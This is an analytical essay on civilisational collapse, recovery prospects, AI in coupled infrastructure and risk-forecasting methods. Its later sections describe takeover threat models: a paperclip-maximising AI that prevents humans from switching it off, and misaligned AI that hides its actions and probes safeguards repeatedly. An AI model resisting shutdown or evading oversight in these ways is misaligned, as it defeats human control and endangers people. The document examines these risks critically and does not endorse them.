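Her reasoning starts with the supplies the dead would leave behind. Food in shops and warehouses could keep the survivors alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm or fish. Many would already know how, because one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could carry on without outside supplies, more than 50 million would still be able to feed themselves.

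Rodriguez takes seriously the evidence that skills do not transfer easily. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 fit and well-supplied men, became stranded in the Arctic and died where the Inuit had hunted successfully for millennia. Office workers who fled to the countryside might fare no better, but subsistence farmers already live where their knowledge applies.

Her argument about scattered groups is mathematical. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000 with the same 99% chance, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, but it is hard to see why a group that large would be almost certain to die out.

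Independence between groups matters here as much as it does between backup pumps. If there were a 5% chance of a disease or a change in climate that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation between the groups would make her calculation too optimistic, but argues that droughts, local wars and crop failures would mostly strike different groups at different times.

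A collapse could also leave too few people for the population to recover. Rodriguez puts the genetic minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, for example, descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly.

Baum and colleagues suggest that the practical minimum may be much higher, because a village needs enough adults to farm, care for children and nurse the sick. Below that number, each death makes the remaining people less able to cope, so a population large enough to avoid inbreeding could still die out. Isolated groups could avoid this by joining together, but they might stay apart for fear of infection or attack.

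Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors drops to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. This threshold is a judgement based in places on a few hours of reading and interviews, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for extinction to be likely among hundreds of millions of survivors. The estimate covers only the first generation or so and leaves out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation.

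### The case for rebuilding

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it did not depend on a single lucky discovery. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the same is true of civilisation, which separate peoples founded at least seven times. He thinks rebuilding would probably be easier than starting from nothing, since most disasters would leave domesticated plants and animals, and survivors could take iron from ruined cities instead of smelting ore.

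William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future*. A Happier World's summary of his chapter on collapse points out that if 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC. They would also have tools, buildings and libraries, and probably some engineers and chemists. The summary's example of quick recovery is Hiroshima, where a limited rail service was running within days of the atomic bomb and the population returned to its earlier size within a decade. But the rest of Japan still had a government, farms and railways, so Hiroshima is limited evidence about how the world would recover from a global collapse.

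Haydn Belfield is more guarded. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says he concluded in his chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, although nobody can rule out either.

Rebuilding could take thousands of years and still succeed. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds typical times for three stages: 2,000 years to established farming, 2,500 from there to a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 to industry. The 2,500-year figure is the best supported because it comes from the histories of 23 regions. No single society went through all three stages at these speeds.

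The starting point matters a great deal. Survivors who still had farms, metal tools and written records might face only the last stage. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialised. After a global collapse, survivors would have to rely on books and abandoned factories instead.

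### The case against rebuilding

Farming started independently many times, but industrialization arguably started only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Historians disagree about why. Jehn therefore thinks survivors would be likely to return to pre-industrial life if they still had farming and a suitable climate, but he is much less sure that they would industrialize again. He also doubts that hunter-gatherers could easily take up farming again. Modern humans lived without farming for most of their 200,000-year history, perhaps because it needs the unusually stable climate of the last 10,000 years or so.

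The most serious obstacle to recovery is that miners have already removed much of the coal near the surface. In the first industrial revolution, cheap coal powered machines that helped people mine more coal and make more machines. Without a cheap source of energy, survivors might never start that feedback loop. If output grew by 0.5% a year while the population grew by 0.6%, the average person would become slightly poorer every year, leaving little surplus to spend on machines or education. Stagnation could then last indefinitely, even without another disaster.

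Charcoal could replace coal for some purposes, but making it takes large areas of forest, on land that people might also want for food. MacAskill (2022) is optimistic about recovery except in a world that has used up its fossil fuels, and cites the writer Lewis Dartnell, who concluded that industrialising without them would be difficult. Some easily reached coal remains, and a small population would need less of it. Metals would be less of a problem, because mining has already brought them to the surface and much of what people have used is still in buildings and rubbish dumps.

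Survivors would also lack skills. Luke Kemp notes in his Aeon essay that most people in industrial societies don't even know how a zip works, because institutions and groups now hold knowledge that individuals once held. Manheim argues that simpler, older techniques may have disappeared too. A library would help, but a book on steelmaking is written for readers who already have bricks, fuel and measuring instruments, each of which takes separate skills to produce.

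Recovery could become harder after each collapse. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* compares technological progress to picking fruit from a tree. Each civilisation takes what is within easy reach, so the next one has to climb higher. If the chance of recovery were 90% after the first collapse, 80% after the second and 60% after the third, the chance of recovering from all three would be about 43%.

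Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated such cycles over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period, it restarts with part of the original stock. In one future, an authoritarian society begins with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so without disasters it lasts 333 years. It then lies dormant for 40 years and restarts with 15% of the original stock, or 60 units, which lasts 50 years. Doubling the share it recovers would double that second period.

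Across the ten futures, the rate of resource use and the share recovered after a collapse generally had the largest effects. This supports the idea that preparing for recovery could matter as much as preventing disasters. But the result is not evidence of how likely recovery is, because Blanco and colleagues chose the numbers to fit each story, and in their model every collapse eventually ends.

### Latent risk

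A latent risk can be harmless, or even useful, while society functions, so a survey of present dangers may miss it. After a collapse, it can make survivors more likely to die out and less likely to rebuild.

The clearest example is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow a sudden stop to solar geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying would offset warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it, which stays in the air for centuries and builds up further if emissions continue. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep spraying them.

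Suppose the particles are offsetting 1.5°C of warming when a global collapse grounds the aircraft. If 1°C of that warming returned within ten years, the world would be warming roughly four times as fast as it has recently. Farmers who had already lost fertiliser, fuel and weather forecasts would also have to cope with a quickly changing climate. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra called this sequence a "double catastrophe" in 2013.

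Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock from Solar Geoengineering*, argue that researchers have often overstated the danger. The particles would remain for some months, leaving time to resume spraying, and several countries could keep spare aircraft and bases. A programme that cooled the planet only slightly would cause only a small shock. These are good arguments for a war, a terrorist attack or a change of government in one country being manageable, but they do not cover a collapse that disables all the countries able to take over. Parker and Irvine accept that such a collapse could defeat the backups. Termination shock therefore adds little to the chance of a collapse but could make one much harder to survive.

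Ordinary climate change is also a latent risk, since it could leave survivors with a worse climate for farming than the first farmers had. Rodriguez left long stagnation out of her estimates of direct extinction. She now thinks such stagnation is somewhat more likely than she once did, mainly because extreme warming could make agriculture difficult for millennia. Weapons are another latent risk. When the Soviet Union broke up, it had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, according to Kemp's Aeon essay, and not all of that material stayed under control. A global collapse could leave several countries' stockpiles unguarded at once.

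Latent risks matter more if rebuilding is slow. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that natural hazards alone have roughly a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in a given year. At that rate, humanity would have a 99.4% chance of surviving 5,000 years of rebuilding. If warming, old weapons and the weakness of small populations added a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 5,000 years would fall to about 60%. If rebuilding took only 500 years, it would be 95%. Humanity's record of surviving natural hazards is a poor guide to its chances after a collapse because the world now contains human-made hazards too.

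### If recovery were certain

A collapse might do lasting harm even if people were sure to rebuild. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining the technology with which a civilisation could cause its own collapse, and argues that researchers should also ask whether a recovered civilisation would flourish. It measures lasting harm in units of extinction. If a civilisation that never collapses has an 80% chance of a good long-term future and a recovered one has a 60% chance, a collapse with certain recovery lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. That is a quarter of the 80 points that extinction would remove, so the lasting harm is 0.25 units.

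The second figure could be lower because a rebuilt civilisation would have fewer easily accessible resources and would have to pass again through a period in which it could destroy itself. It could also have worse values. Belfield thinks the question of which ethical and political systems a recovered world would have is more important than whether recovery happens. Some philosophers expect survivors of a catastrophe to be less trusting, cooperative and democratic, and luck may explain much of today's level of democracy.

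That expectation is not well supported. Which societies would do best depends on the disaster, and in the simulations of nuclear winter, Australia and New Zealand, both democracies, suffer less than most countries. Survivors might also blame dictators for the war. But it is just as easy to imagine whoever controls the remaining grain governing by force, and there has been no worldwide recovery to check either guess against.

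Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues more generally that effects on the long-term future can matter even when they are not drastic. Power, values and institutions could become effectively permanent at certain moments, and a collapse might determine who was in charge at such a moment. The argument depends on such lasting effects. Baum and colleagues note that if present actions do not change the long-term path, even someone who values all future welfare equally has reason to focus on near-term welfare. Preventing a collapse would still matter greatly for near-term welfare because it could save billions of lives.

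## How AI changes the risks of coupled systems

Power grids, railways and financial markets could fail in cascades long before anyone used artificial intelligence (AI) to run them. Most AI today is machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A language model, for instance, learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, so it can plan several steps, run other software, check the results and continue with little supervision.

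AI can change the risk of a coupled system in four ways. It can add a component that nobody fully understands, link systems that used to be separate, make many users fail in the same way because they all depend on it, or help find and repair faults. One product can do several of these things at once. If five power companies used the same model to plan repairs, it might shorten many blackouts, but it might also send all five companies' crews to the wrong places on the same day.

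### Perrow's theory applied to AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) was an early attempt to apply Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. Maas argued that many AI systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Engineers cannot prove how a machine-learning system will behave or test it in every situation it will meet. Programs that trade shares or defend computer networks also react to one another faster than a person can intervene. Maas thought many uses of AI might be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

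He also expected operators to get fewer warnings. When a valve sticks briefly at a power plant, engineers can recognise a near-accident and learn from it, but it may be unclear what a near-accident would look like in an AI system. Monitors and automatic fail-safes add parts that can fail unnoticed, and people may trust them too much. In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified and shot down friendly aircraft. Maas cites this as a case where people could have refused the system's proposals but approved them out of habit.

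He thought the danger was smaller where people act slowly on an AI system's output. A court that uses a program to advise on prison sentences has time to look for errors, but in a battle the side that stops to check may lose.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart. They considered the AI of the time complex but "not tightly coupled", because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected later systems to be more tightly coupled. They also added two properties to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Anyone can download a model, so AI is more widely available than nuclear reactors, which very few people can build. AI is incomplete in that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on unfamiliar data.

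Both papers argue by analogy, sometimes loosely. Bianchi and colleagues present Chernobyl as confirming Perrow's theory, although Perrow concluded that it was not truly a system accident. Some of their AI examples are also ordinary component failures. In one, police arrested an innocent man after a translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them". The failure was serious, but it happened because people acted on one component's wrong output, not because of the kind of unforeseeable interaction that Perrow described.

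Their reason for calling AI loosely coupled, however, is now out of date. More than a billion people use AI, and agents can work across many systems at machine speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, cites an international assessment which found that agents were carrying out longer sequences of actions with less oversight, but were still unreliable on some complex tasks. Widespread use alone does not create tight coupling, since people asking for recipes hardly affect one another. Agents do affect one another when they act on the same system, as when a thousand of them place orders in one market.

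### A component that is hard to inspect

Older translation programs worked in separate steps, such as identifying parts of speech and then choosing words, and engineers could check the result of each step. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a single neural network now does the whole job, so those checkpoints are gone. If a factory or power company made a similar change, staff might see that a decision was wrong but not be able to tell where the error arose.

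The faster a system makes decisions, the more damage its errors do before anyone notices them. Suppose a clerk decides 100 benefit applications a day and gets 1% wrong. If the office discovers the problem after five days, it has five bad decisions to correct. A program with the same error rate that decides 100,000 applications a day would make 5,000 bad decisions in that time. Bianchi and colleagues mention an automated system in India that denied food rations to an applicant, who later starved.

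Requiring a person to approve actions solves this only if that person can review them properly. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Someone who must review 600 actions an hour has six seconds for each. If software sends only the most consequential 1% for approval, the reviewer has ten minutes for each of those six actions, but the software must identify them correctly.

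Suppliers can also update an AI model faster than its users can test it. If a supplier updates a model every two months and a hospital needs six months to test each version, the hospital must either wait or use versions it has not fully tested. This mismatch makes a dangerous fault harder to catch, if one exists.

Known failures of AI components have mostly harmed individuals or single organisations. A faulty component could contribute to a societal collapse only if it controlled something many people need and its failure spread or lasted.

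### Links between separate systems

An AI agent with access to a firm's email, accounts and warehouse software connects systems that were previously linked only through an employee. The employee had to read a message, decide whether it made sense and type in an order, and that delay was a buffer. An agent may do all of this in seconds, so a mistaken or malicious message can lead to a payment or a shipment before anyone sees it. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening such a link by having the system ask for confirmation before it acts.

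Financial markets have long used programs that react to one another. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. An automatic pause in trading an important futures contract helped to stop the fall. It lasted only five seconds, but that was a long time for the programs involved. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents, so the crash is evidence about the danger of speed, not about advanced AI. Maas discusses a possible "flash war", in which rival military or cyber systems similarly escalate a conflict before commanders understand it.

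Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, studied how groups of AI agents could produce effects that nobody designed. They surveyed earlier research and constructed two hypothetical scenarios, one about a power grid with many trading agents and one about social welfare. In the grid scenario, they identified four patterns:

- Agents follow one another into the same trades and make the market volatile.
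- Agents keep prices high without any explicit agreement to do so.
- Agents of different kinds interact chaotically.
- Agents develop their own ways of communicating.

In the welfare scenario, interacting agents produce an implicit system of social scoring.

The first pattern could affect a physical grid. Suppose 500,000 homes have batteries that each charge at 5 kilowatts, and their agents all start charging when the electricity price falls below the same level. Demand would jump by 2,500 megawatts, about equal to the generation Spain had lost when its 2025 blackout became unstoppable. If each agent waited for a random time of up to an hour, demand would rise by only about 42 megawatts a minute. This delay is easy to add, but someone first has to know that the agents share a rule.

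Maas recommended using varied AI systems so that they would not all react alike. The chaotic pattern that Darius and colleagues describe suggests that variety is not enough, because different agents can also destabilise a market by responding to one another. They identify possible dangers but don't measure how often these occur, and they say research on the subject is just beginning.

### One model with many users

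*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that a few of the most advanced models and datasets dominate the field. Thousands of firms can build products on the same model, so a flaw in that model or a bad update to it could affect them all. The CrowdStrike outage was a failure of this kind, although it was caused by an ordinary software fault, not AI.

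A shared AI error might be harder to notice than a crashed computer. Suppose 40 water companies use one model to forecast demand, and the model underestimates the effect of an unusual heatwave. The forecasts look plausible, and managers may trust them more because they agree with one another. All 40 companies let their reservoirs run too low, so when the shortage arrives, the neighbouring companies that would normally lend water have none to spare.

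*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes such a common-cause failure from a cascade. The two need different remedies. Cutting the pipes between the water companies would leave their forecasts wrong and stop them from sharing the remaining water. Using different models could help, as long as the models did not share training data or a data centre.

Using a variety of AI models can lead to more failures overall than using only the best one. Suppose ten hospitals all use the best model, which fails in one year out of 100, while ten others each use a different model that fails in one year out of 50. The first group would have half as many hospital failures in the long run, but if the failures came from the model itself, all ten hospitals would fail together. A hospital that chooses the best model for its own patients therefore has little reason to consider the risk to the whole region.

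Market concentration means that many users could fail together, but it doesn't measure how likely this is. Two firms may use the same model for different tasks, or one may check its output while the other accepts it automatically. To estimate the risk, researchers need to know which important decisions depend on a model and what its users would do without it.

### Whether AI makes infrastructure safer

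AI may also prevent many of the failures that would otherwise start a cascade. It can search software for security flaws, watch networks for unusual activity and help staff respond. In a 2018 paper, Maas asked whether newer AI systems might reliably recognise signs of failure in others. This has partly happened, since AI tools now find serious flaws in widely used software.

Systems that use AI should be compared with existing systems, including the errors their human operators make. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood their reactor for about two hours. A program that compared all the available readings might have detected sooner that the core was losing water. In the cascade model where each failure causes R others on average, a tool that lowered R from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the average cascade, from ten failures to five.

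But some of these gains do not need AI. In the Iberian blackout, operators switched important voltage-control equipment by hand and ran out of time. An ordinary automatic switch could have connected the equipment faster and would have been easier to test than an AI system. AI also might not have helped at Three Mile Island, where a monitor that used the misleading valve indicator could have made the same mistake as the operators.

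AI tools may find flaws faster than staff can safely fix them. If the tools find 100 flaws a week and staff can safely fix 60, the list of known but unfixed flaws grows by 400 in ten weeks. Finding a flaw that already exists is not harmful in itself, but attackers can use similar tools to find it. Rushed repairs can also cause outages, as may have happened at the NSA in November 2026. If staff can't keep up, more capacity for testing and installing repairs might improve safety more than a better tool for finding flaws.

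AI could make infrastructure safer in most years and still increase the risk of an extreme failure. Suppose ordinary infrastructure failures kill 200 people a year in some country, and AI prevents half of those deaths. If reliance on AI also created a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed 20,000 people, the expected toll would be 120 deaths a year, with 100 from ordinary failures and 20 from the possible disaster. That would still be a large improvement. But if the disaster killed 200,000 people, the expected toll would rise to 300 deaths a year, more than the original 200.

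A good record in ordinary years does not show whether AI has reduced catastrophic risk. That depends on whether people keep other ways of running essential services, and on how similar the AI systems in those services are.

### Sudden takeover and accumulated harm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive AI catastrophe with an accumulative one. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, and the usual example is a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips prevents humans from turning it off and converts the world's resources into paperclips. It does this without hating anyone, because staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal.

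An accumulative catastrophe has many smaller causes. AI-related harms gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040:

1. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has spread.
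2. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
3. The blackouts bring down weakened financial markets and set off riots.
4. Distrust obstructs the repairs, and governments occupied with crises at home cannot organise a global response.
5. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the world faces a collapse that may be irreversible.

The scenario is most convincing in describing how earlier harms could hinder recovery. Real blackouts ended partly because crews cooperated, neighbours sent help and most people stayed calm. A society in which nobody believed official instructions might lose some of those advantages, and an engineer who examined only the grid would miss this vulnerability.

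The scenario is less convincing about the shock. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened world, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids is an enormous disturbance that might cause a catastrophe even in a society with healthy institutions. The scenario therefore does not show how much of the damage would come from the accumulated harms.

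The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is from collapse to permanent collapse. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic is evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but it did not cause a collapse, let alone a permanent one. She also mentions a weaker hypothesis, an accumulative global catastrophe, which is easier to defend than the existential version.

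Others are too confident that civilization would recover from a collapse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a collapse without recovery possible but extremely improbable. They cite Luisa Rodriguez, but her estimates covered only the first generation or so and cannot support that conclusion.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence over economies, governments and cultures, even if these systems kept working. It argues that the systems serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers influence them deliberately. Workers, soldiers and taxpayers also have influence because the systems couldn't function without them. If AI could replace people in all these roles, both kinds of influence might weaken.

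In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays workers 60. AI then makes it ten times larger, but the workers' share falls to 6%. They still receive 60 units, but their spending now guides a much smaller part of production. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost four times as much, the workers' 60 units would buy only as many necessities as 15 once did. People could struggle to survive in a rich economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

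A government could prevent this by taxing the new wealth and sharing it. But Kulveit and colleagues think governments would have less reason to do so once their revenue came from AI companies and AI had replaced many police officers and soldiers. They compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison only partly supports their argument, since Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. It was already one when it found oil, which suggests that existing institutions can matter a great deal.

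Culture could change in a similar way. Today, the need for living supporters limits movements that harm their own followers. If AI systems produced, selected and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could spread with less help from people. The three changes could also reinforce one another. A company that grew rich from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues think this would make the process particularly hard to resist, even if people saw it coming.

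Competition can push firms and countries to hand control to AI even if nobody plans the overall shift. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not, and a country that relies on human officers may fear a faster enemy. The pressure is weaker in some areas. For example, a country would probably lose little trade or military power by keeping human judges and juries.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both underestimate resistance. He says the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people actually organise against technologies that threaten them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI differently,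 so disempowerment might not happen everywhere.

This is a good criticism of any account in which the public is passive, but it isn't quite fair to either paper. In Kasirzadeh's account, people resist surveillance, but governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and argue that AI could help a state predict and prevent them. Jedlička also concedes that machine-breaking, one of his own examples, often had only a short-lived effect.

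Resistance could also make a crisis worse. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval caused by expectations of very advanced AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives. He compares the effect of these expectations to a bank run that starts from a false belief. Conflict over AI might therefore slow disempowerment or be the shock in an accumulative catastrophe.

As with collapse, permanence is the hardest step to establish. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even terrible regimes have depended on people and eventually fell if they could not meet people's basic needs. To remove that limit, AI would have to maintain its own power supply, factories and weapons without much human help. As long as human technicians were necessary, they would have some power to bargain or refuse. Once they were no longer needed, a society with very reliable infrastructure could be harder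 for people to take back, because the system would keep running even when it did not meet their needs.

### When the result is existential

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that can overlap. The main possibilities compare as follows:

| Course of events | Collapse? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
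| An AI fault causes a cascade, and people recover | Possibly | No |
| Accumulated harms and a shock cause a global collapse | Yes | Only if survivors die out or never rebuild |
| People permanently lose their influence to AI | Not necessarily | Yes, even if the economy thrives |
| A misaligned AI takes permanent control | Not necessarily | Yes |

The analysis combines the routes in one equation, which in simpler notation is

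chance of an existential outcome = p × (1 − Q) + d

Here p is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance that people then avoid every permanent loss. The last term, d, is the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. If p were 4%, Q 95% and d 1%, the total would be 0.2% + 1%, or 1.2%. If better preparation raised Q to 99%, the first part would fall to 0.04%, but the total would fall only to 1.04%. These numbers are invented, and the analysis includes no estimates.

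Q can also be misleading on its own. Suppose the 4% chance of catastrophe consists of 3% for kinds from which people always recover and 1% for a kind that has a one-in-five chance of being permanent. If governments cut the 3% to 1%, then p falls to 2% and Q falls from 95% to 90%. Recovery after a catastrophe looks less likely only because governments prevented many of the catastrophes that people would have recovered from. The existential risk is the same, and fewer people are likely to die.

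The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the last ones. Researchers can observe AI systems making mistakes and measure how quickly staff detect and correct them, but they can only infer whether a collapse or a loss of influence would last forever. According to the analysis, evidence for one step should not be treated as evidence for the whole chain.

### Misaligned AI as a separate danger

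Some researchers worry less about fragile infrastructure than about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from what people intended. Grey and Segerie classify misalignment separately from systemic risks, which come from the way AI becomes part of society. A highly capable misaligned system might cause a catastrophe even if infrastructure were resilient, because it could look for weaknesses, hide its actions and adapt when people responded. Spare transformers and good plans for restarting the grid after a blackout would not necessarily stop it.

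Defences that work well against accidents can be much weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a power company has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. An accidental fault gets past all three one time in 1,000. An attacker with 20 independent attempts at each safeguard has about an 88% chance of getting past each one and a 68% chance of getting past all three. This assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts, so detecting them early would matter more than adding another similar safeguard.

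*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that an AI could seek resources or try to keep running because doing so would help it achieve some other goal, but says this does not mean every capable AI would. To gain control over the world, an AI would need not only intelligence but also access to money, machines or people, and enough time to use them before anyone intervened.

Coupling affects how easily people could shut down an AI system. They can switch off a model that runs on known computers, but this becomes harder if copies run in several countries, and more harmful if hospitals and power companies cannot work without it. Independent fallback systems and staff who can still work by hand would reduce that harm. These measures could therefore help people stop a misaligned system if they detected it in time, though they would not make the system itself safe.

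Geographic dispersal offers less protection once a capable AI has gained control. If the AI were trying to eliminate humanity, it could search for every scattered group of survivors, so the groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent.

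## How such failures can be foreseen

Spare transformers, manual controls and alternative AI models help only if they are in place before a failure, so people need to anticipate what might go wrong. Researchers have methods for listing dangers, tracing how one fault leads to another and estimating probabilities. Most of these methods work best on failures that resemble earlier ones.

### Surveys and horizon scans

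In a hazard survey, researchers gather possible hazards from documents and experts, merge duplicates and sort the results into a catalogue. The largest such catalogue for whole societies, according to the literature review *What could go wrong?*, drew on 1,714 documents and 54 interviews and lists 153 possible crises, from hyperinflation to a loss of broadband. Such a long list is useful for checking what a plan has left out, but a government can't tell from it where to start, and it includes only dangers that somebody has already described.

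Horizon scanning is a search for dangers that have had little attention. Participants propose issues, discuss them and vote until a short list remains. In a 2024 scan, 32 scientists proposed 96 issues and cut them to 15, including the loss of a major trade hub and cascading failures in food supply. A drawback of voting is that an issue may lose because only one participant understands it.

A horizon scan that recruits its participants from researchers on existential and global catastrophic risk could easily miss weaknesses that are obvious to people in Lagos or Nairobi. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the publications in this field that Sundaram and Mani found, and authors in Africa for 1.1%.

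### How 302 hazards became ten

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes a standard list of hazards for governments, compiled with the International Science Council (ISC). The original list had 302 entries. In 2023 the two bodies, with researchers from Cambridge, University College London and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, tried to find out which hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe.

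They sent a survey to specialists in expert groups linked to UNDRR and used 254 of the responses. For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate, leaving out any hazard with fewer than five answers. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict said yes, which gave it 100% agreement. Flash floods got more votes in favour, 38, but 39 people disagreed, so agreement was only 49%. The ten hazards with the most agreement were these, in no order of importance:

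| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, hazards of the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet) |
| Social | International armed conflict, environmental damage from conflict |

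The list shows which hazards these specialists agreed could escalate, but not how likely escalation is or how many people would die. The agreement rule would rank a hazard with five votes in favour and none against above one with 90 in favour and ten against, although five votes are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The International Science Council report describes how algal blooms kill fish and poison seafood, but doesn't explain how they could kill 10% of humanity.

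Respondents also said that climate change and AI were missing. UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) explains that the original list excluded both underlying drivers of disaster, such as climate change, and hazards that coincide or set one another off. The final ten could therefore include infrastructure disruption but not a blackout during a heatwave.

UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) reports that the revised list has 281 hazards. Each hazard's profile now has a diagram showing what can trigger it and what it can trigger, but not unrelated hazards that happen to coincide with it. The revisers also dissolved the entry on the Internet of Things, one of the ten, when they reorganised the cyber hazards. None of the changes they describe to the technological entries adds one for AI. A hazard's place in a ranking can thus depend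 on how the compilers divided up the list. UNDRR and ISC say that nobody has done comparable work on exposure and vulnerability.

### Structured expert judgement

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answer precise questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The method produces a range of estimates with reasons attached, but it cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

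*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. From a list of 24 AI risks, each expert estimated the severity of those within their expertise. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming organisations took no additional measures. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

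The threshold for "catastrophic" was unusually low, however. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A million deaths is one eight-hundredth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and an expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues accept that a small change in the scale could move a risk across the 10% line, and they present the averages as summaries of belief.

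A reader also cannot add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 could occur only together, in the same disaster, the chance would be 10%. The study did not collect estimates of the combined chance.

The experts also judged information, finance and national security to be the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, and agriculture, which uses less AI, to be among the least vulnerable. But farms need fuel, payments and communications, and most deaths in a global collapse would come from lack of food. Asking experts about one sector at a time can hide this dependence.

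### Fault trees

Engineers use a fault tree to work backward from one unwanted event. They ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach component failures with known rates. An "and" joins causes that must occur together, and an "or" joins causes that are each sufficient. The finished tree gives a probability for the event and shows which combinations of faults produce it.

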